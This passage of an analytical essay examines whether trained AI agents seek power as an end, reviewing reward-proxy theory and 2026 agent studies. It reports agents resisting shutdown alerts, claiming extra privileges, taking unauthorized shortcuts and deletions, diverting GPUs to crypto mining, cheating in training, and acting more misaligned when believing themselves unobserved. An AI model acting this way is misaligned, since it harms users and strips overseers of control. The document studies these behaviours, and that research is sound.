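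The example has three states. The agent starts in a common state, which gives a reward of 0 and is hard to leave. From there it can reach an instrumental state, which gives a reward of −1 per step, and then a terminal state, which gives a large reward M. It then returns to the common state. Suppose M is 20 and the agent has a 0.01 chance of leaving the common state each time it tries. One trip around the loop takes 102 steps on average and earns a total reward of 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step.

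Suppose the proxy gives the instrumental state a reward of 1 instead of −1 and is otherwise correct. The agent then earns 21 in proxy reward every 102 steps by following the loop, but it can earn 1 on every step by staying in the instrumental state.

| Policy | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go around the loop, as intended | about 0.21 | about 0.19 |
| Stay in the instrumental state | 1 | −1 |

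An agent that maximizes the proxy stays in the instrumental state, which is the worst it could do by the true reward. A little confusion is enough to cause this. The instrumental state is one step away from a reward of 20, so its value is about 18.6 higher than the common state's. A β of about 0.1 raises its reward from −1 to 1, and anything above about 0.06 makes staying the best policy under the proxy. Marklund and colleagues proved that the same thing happens however small β is, if M is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave. With a β of 0.01, for example, M has to be a little over 100.

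A proxy like this can easily come from human feedback. In a common method, people compare short clips of an agent's behavior, and an algorithm infers rewards that would explain their choices. The algorithm assumes people add up the rewards within each clip. If people also consider where the clip leaves the agent, the algorithm treats value as reward. Marklund and colleagues showed that, with one-move clips and unlimited data, the algorithm learns V\* itself, up to a constant.

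They believe this explains an older result with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. Borja Ibarz and colleagues reported in 2018 that an agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top rung. Finishing the level ends the game, but the agent can keep getting reward at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

Power could fit this pattern. A reviewer comparing two transcripts of the sales agent may well prefer the one in which it has just obtained database access, because a report is likely to follow. The learned reward would then give some credit for access, which the agent can request every day, whereas it delivers a report only once a quarter. The developer could avoid the problem by rewarding only finished reports, although the agent would probably learn more slowly. An agent trained with credit for access would have a bad reward,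 so it would not confirm Turner's hypothesis. The theorem also assumes that the agent maximizes its reward, but Turner denies that trained agents must do so.

Marklund and colleagues also describe a way for an AI to treat self-preservation as an end. Suppose a person wants the agent to shut down. A proxy reward that confuses means with ends gives the agent some reward for steps toward shutdown, because those steps are useful. The agent can collect this reward only while it is running, so it may keep approaching shutdown without ever getting there. But self-preservation still seems to be a means here, because the agent stays on to collect more reward for approaching shutdown, and that reward is its end.

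### Would varied training cure power-seeking?

The shield and key experiments show that an agent can keep pursuing a means after it stops being useful, even when its reward is correct and the pursuit hurts its performance. They do not show how often this happens, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to bring the fault out. The agents in the two games were also small, and each pursued one kind of object with a fixed appearance. Power takes many forms, and an agent that valued it in general would need some concept of what those forms have in common. The agents in these games had no such concept, though a language model may well have one.

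Longer games removed the agent's attachment to shields because they included many moments when a shield was useless. Adding variety to training may not do the same for power. More access and computing time help with accounting, travel booking and programming alike, so a developer who adds new kinds of jobs mostly adds jobs in which power is useful. The developer would need jobs that resemble the mazes with ten keys and three chests, where extra access is available but unnecessary, and taking it lowers the reward. This seems feasible for familiar kinds of power, even if one job in ten has to be of this type. For example, if a clerk has already emailed the agent the spreadsheet it needs, the developer can penalize the agent for asking to see the database.

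This is harder to do for kinds of power that the developer has not thought of, such as a copy of the agent on somebody else's computers. Shah and colleagues point out that researchers often fail to foresee the variety they need even for sorting images. An automated search for high-regret jobs might find some of the gaps, but the best version of that method relied on knowing the perfect score, which nobody can calculate for most office work. The method also needs a reward that is reliable in the cases that expose the fault. If the agent skims a little money that its user never misses, it still gets full reward and its measured regret is zero, so training on more jobs of the same kind would not discourage the habit.

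## What language-model agents have done in tests and in training

Companies now train language models on long tasks with real tools, and in 2026 several groups tested how these agents behave when they have a chance to gain power. The results are relevant to Turner's two predictions: that agents are easier to steer toward power than toward other goals, and that they seek power in unfamiliar situations without a larger plan.

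### Are agents easier to steer toward power?

A few extra sentences in a prompt can greatly change how a model responds to a chance to gain power. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) used 76 written scenarios that tempt a model to avoid shutdown, copy itself, gain extra privileges or deceive its overseers. He added one of two endings to each prompt. One told the model to put its objective first and keep control of the resources it needed. The other told it to be transparent, accept human overrides, and not resist shutdown or copy itself. A second model then judged whether each answer proposed or endorsed the behavior in the scenario.

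Hoscilowicz tested models with 4 billion and 30 billion weights from Qwen3, a family made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The base version has only learned to predict text. The instruct version has also learned to follow instructions, and the thinking version has learned to reason at length.

| Qwen3 version | Ending that favors power | Ending that forbids it | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
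| 4B base | 66% | 24% | 42 |
| 4B instruct | 72% | 4% | 68 |
| 4B thinking | 82% | 10% | 72 |
| 30B base | 60% | 25% | 35 |
| 30B instruct | 82% | 3% | 79 |
| 30B thinking | 73% | 4% | 69 |

The models were plainly easy to steer, but Hoscilowicz tested no other goal for comparison. Most of the gap probably comes from general obedience to the prompt, since the versions trained to follow instructions had much larger gaps than the base versions. He also didn't compare either ending with a prompt that had neither, so the table doesn't show whether it was easier to push the models toward power or away from it.

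The ending that favored power also gave the model a reason to want it, which was to finish an objective. A model that proposed copying itself was treating power as a means to that objective, as the prompt had suggested.

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) put each language model they tested in charge of a Linux computer in a sealed environment. They used a language model as a judge to detect power-seeking. To check that the judge would notice it, they explicitly told Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 40 runs to acquire extra privileges, go beyond its assigned tasks and persist when told to stop. The judge found power-seeking in all 40 runs, and human reviewers agreed. Azarm and colleagues didn't try telling the model to pursue some other goal, such as saving money or keeping tidy records.

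Even if they had, power could not have beaten a score of 40 out of 40. A fair comparison needs nudges weak enough to fail some of the time, such as a passing hint or a handful of training examples, so that an experimenter can measure how strong a nudge each goal requires. Neither study made such a comparison, so Turner's first prediction remains untested. gwern's only evidence that it had already come true was that language models are easy to steer in general.

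### Do agents seek power when nobody asks?

In the main part of SysAdmin, nobody told the models to seek power. Seven models did ordinary administration jobs, ten to a conversation, and the judge looked for actions that went beyond what each job required. For example, a model asked to create a read-only account for an auditor might also give itself full administrator rights. The judge flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks, or 1.82 percent. Human reviewers rejected 11 of those verdicts, leaving 40 tasks, or 1.4 percent.

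Some of the 40 are doubtful too. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest corrected rate, 5.6 percent, while no other model exceeded 1.6 percent. It could see the names of upcoming jobs, and after finishing one it would start the next, guessing the instructions from the name. Azarm and colleagues attribute part of its rate to this kind of hallucination. But the count could also be too low, because they had adjusted the judge to ignore unneeded administrator commands where such commands are standard practice, and people reviewed only a sample of the 2,749 tasks that the judge had cleared.

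Azarm and colleagues describe their baseline condition as a measure of "intrinsic propensity", meaning what a model does when nobody threatens it or warns it about shortcuts. This is different from valuing power as an end. They chose jobs in which extra power would be useful but not essential, so an agent that took some may just have been prudent. Agents that needed 16 to 20 turns to do a job sought power in 8.7 percent of cases, compared with 1.0 percent for those that needed five or fewer. Longer jobs offer more opportunities to seek power, but the difference is also what one would expect if agents seek extra access when they get stuck.

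Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 showed the behavior closest to self-preservation. In some runs, the prompt included a warning that the model would be terminated if it passed less than 70 percent of the tests. When its pass rate was 69 percent, Opus went back to fix jobs it had failed and gave the threshold as its reason. It may have done this to keep running, but 70 percent also looks like a performance target, and fixing failed jobs did its user no harm.

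The rate of 1.82 percent excludes a more common kind of resistance. The experimenters sometimes interrupted a run with a security alert that told the model to abandon its work and included the correct verification code. Opus rejected 60 to 70 percent of these alerts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rejected about 40 percent. These refusals matter because continued operation is a form of power. However, Opus's stated reason was that the alert had arrived as a user message and must have come from an impostor who had stolen the code. It was wrong, but an agent that stopped work for anyone with a stolen code would also be unsafe.

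### What happened when the shortcut was useless

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, did more to find out why agents misbehave. They built seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a cloud service is about to run out of credits. The agent is supposed to reduce the service's usage and request an extension, but it can also take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. The researchers ran ten models three times on each of eight versions of every task, 1,680 runs in total.

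The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. In the basic version, which forbade the shortcut but left the official procedure open, agents took it in 4 of 210 runs. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, the number rose to 37 of 210. Telling the agents that success was critical made no difference.

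Two other versions are more relevant to whether the agents sought power as an end in itself. The rules permitted the shortcut in both, but it helped complete the task in only one. Agents took the shortcut in about 8 percent of runs when it helped and about 0.5 percent when it didn't. If they had wanted other teams' credits or control of the shutdown system for their own sake, they should have kept taking them when doing so was allowed but didn't help with the task.

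Of these experiments, this one is the closest to the fork where both agents know that the extra options are worthless, and nearly all the tested agents behaved like the one that uses power only as a means. The match is imperfect because some of the shortcuts bring little lasting power. In one task, for example, the shortcut is to move money into a restricted reserve so that an audit will pass. Making a shortcut useless for the task may also have made it useless for anything else, in which case an agent that valued power would have ignored it too.

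The order in which the agents acted also suggests that they were mostly trying to finish the job. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the records of all 86 cases and found that in 83 the agent took a shortcut aimed at completing the task. In 74 of those, it had tried the official procedure first. The researchers found no sign of coherent planning against the user. This fits part of Turner's second prediction, that there would be no larger plan, though the agents did have the smaller plan of completing the task. They caution that behavior alone doesn't reveal a model's goals.

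Turner's prediction is also about situations unlike the agent's training. SysAdmin adapted its jobs from a public collection of command-line tasks, and developers probably train their models on many similar ones. Neither group could compare its tests with the models' training, which the companies keep private. The low rates therefore come from work that may be quite familiar to these models.

### Exceeding permission and seeking power

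Agents overstep their instructions much more often than they seek power. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 44 real cases in which an agent did something its user had not authorized, and expanded them into 286 test tasks. They ran four recent models on every task, at two levels of reasoning effort and with three sets of agent software. The agents went beyond what the user had allowed in 19.2 percent of the 6,864 runs.

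These actions are alarming for anyone who delegates work to an agent, but many of them gained the agent nothing. In the paper's opening example, a user asks an agent to suggest which e-mails she could archive or delete, and the agent deletes several promotional messages itself. In another, an agent allowed to consult a programming forum posts a reply there from the user's account. Neither agent ends up with more money, access or computing time. Both made a decision that belonged to the user, which is a failure of obedience or understanding.

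An agent can also seek power without breaking any rules. If the sales agent had permission to reserve as many processors as it liked, it might reserve far more than the report needs. Zhang and colleagues would not count this as a violation, although it is what Turner described in the mild version of his story. The rate of unauthorized actions can therefore be higher or lower than the rate of power-seeking.

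A few of the violations look more relevant to power-seeking. When a user asked for a sales target that was somewhere in the agent's workspace, Gemini 3.8 Flash searched outside the workspace, read a private finance file, and kept searching until it ran out of steps, without delivering the figure. Access to private files is a kind of power, but the model may just not have known where to look, since it often kept exploring like this instead of finishing its work.

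Zhang and colleagues also found that agents overstepped in 14.0 percent of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6 percent of the runs in which they did not. Asking may have cleared up misunderstandings about what the user allowed, although agents that ask may also be more careful in general. Researchers could use the same runs to test Turner's view better by comparing how often agents commit violations that would give them more access or resources with how often they commit other violations in otherwise similar tasks. If agents valued power, they should overstep more often when doing so would give them more of it.

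### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

In Turner's invented story, an agent that earns money online for its user skims a little into its own Bitcoin wallet. Something similar may have happened during the training of ROME, a programming agent built by a research team affiliated with Alibaba. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's paper, the firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers early one morning, some of it typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an intruder, but the alerts recurred over several runs and coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had diverted graphics processors from training to mining, without being instructed to and although its tasks didn't require it.

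Mining cryptocurrency could plausibly help an agent gain power, since digital money could let agents set up businesses and exchange funds (Axios, *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*, 2026). ROME's developers do not report whether the mining earned anything or who would have received the proceeds. In Turner's story, the agent keeps the money in its own wallet, which makes the money look like power for the agent's sake.

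The stories also differ in what training had rewarded. Turner's agent was already earning money for somebody, so skimming some of it was close to its existing job. ROME was trained mainly on programming, where computing time is often useful but money seldom is. For Turner's explanation to apply, a rewarded tendency to use computing resources would have to generalize to turning those resources into money. A language model has learned that computing resources can be used to make money, but nobody has shown that ROME's behavior arose this way.

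The developers call the mining and other security violations "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning. They don't explain what purpose the mining would have served, and they did not establish a motive. A LessWrong post, *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*, inferred that the agent wanted funds to help with its task, but commenters objected that nothing in the paper supports this. One pointed out that the account appears in the paper's section on preparing training data, and wondered whether a stronger model generating examples to train ROME was responsible.

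Another commenter quoted a later statement attributed to Alibaba. According to it, a model was supposed to investigate unusually high processor use on a server, and it simulated a cryptocurrency miner so that it would have something suspicious to investigate. The statement also places everything inside an isolated test environment, whereas the paper describes activity outside the intended environment and a real loss of computing capacity. If the statement is right, the agent simulated the miner to carry out its assignment and was not seeking power.

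Even the paper's version gives Turner only limited support. If reward were strengthening a drive for power, the violations should have become more frequent during training, but the developers found that they occurred intermittently, with no clear pattern over time. The developers do not report whether the episodes with mining earned more reward than others, which anyone with the training logs could check.

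### A power-hungry character learned from text

An agent could also value power for its own sake without having learned to do so from rewarded tasks. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei describes one way this might happen. He first argues, much as Turner does, that a model trained on many tasks in which power helps may "generalize the lesson". It may acquire "an inherent tendency to seek power", or it may reason about each new task in a way that predictably leads it to seek power as a means.

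Amodei presents this as the usual argument that AI will inevitably try to take over, but he doesn't accept it. He thinks people who don't build AI systems underestimate how often tidy stories about them turn out wrong. It is especially hard to predict from first principles how a model will generalize from millions of training environments. He also objects that, in this argument, a model single-mindedly pursues one goal, whereas real models have a wide range of humanlike motivations.

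The complaint about single-mindedness doesn't apply to Turner, who expects a network to contain many shards, some of them kind. But Turner's sixth premise is a guess about how training generalizes, so it is open to the doubt about prediction. That doubt is a strong objection to "likely" and a much weaker one to "a decent chance". Amodei himself regards misaligned AI as a real risk that is hard to address, and objects mainly to theoretical arguments that it is inevitable or even probable.

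Amodei's alternative starts with the text that models learn from before reinforcement learning, which is full of human characters and science-fiction machines that rebel. A model learns to imitate many such characters, which Amodei calls personas, and later training mostly selects among them. One persona might be power-hungry, as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than the mastermind's goals. A model with this persona would value power as an end without having learned to do so from rewarded tasks.

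An experiment at Anthropic shows that a model's picture of itself can strongly affect its behavior. Researchers told Claude not to cheat in its training environments, but some of them made cheating possible. Claude cheated, concluded that it must be a "bad person", and went on to other destructive behavior. The researchers solved this by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, to help them understand the environments. Cheating then no longer implied that Claude was bad.

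If power works in the same way, it matters a great deal whether the sales agent has permission. An agent that asks the IT department for access and gets it is behaving like a conscientious employee. Rewarding it may strengthen that character, along with the habit of asking. A conscientious employee also gives access back when the job is done. Rewarding an agent that secretly takes access without asking could strengthen a much worse character. Under Turner's argument, both cases count as reinforced power-seeking.

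### Comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning

Turner's and Amodei's accounts differ on when a taste for power should appear. If it comes from a character the model learned from text, as in Amodei's account, a suitable prompt should bring it out before reinforcement learning begins. On Turner's account, it should be weak or absent at that stage and grow as the agent earns reward for tasks that involve gaining power. To test this, a developer could save a copy of the model before reinforcement learning, then offer both the copy and the trained model power that is useless for the task and soon expires.

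Hoscilowicz's base and thinking models differ in more than reinforcement learning, so they are not such a pair. The base models also follow instructions less reliably, so their answers are weaker evidence of what they would choose. The developer would do better to start from a model that already follows instructions. It would also do better to count each version's attempts to gain power rather than its successes, because training also makes an agent more competent.

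Even an increase after training might only mean that reinforcement learning had selected a power-hungry character that was already there. The developer could therefore train two copies for the same length of time on the same office jobs. One copy would have to obtain the access and computing time it needed, while the other would start every job with everything supplied. If only the first copy later sought power it had no use for, the cause would probably be that training had rewarded power-seeking. If both did, the cause would probably be something else in the training. The developer could then test the copies with kinds of power that neither had met in training. If the first copy had learned to get database access and now also tried to get money, it would have learned something more general than a habit of asking for database access.

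Both copies would also have to behave in the test as they do in ordinary use. When Anthropic's researchers altered a test model's internal activity so that it believed nobody was evaluating it, the model became more misaligned. If an agent is offered access it has no use for and recognizes the offer as a test, it might decline for that reason alone.
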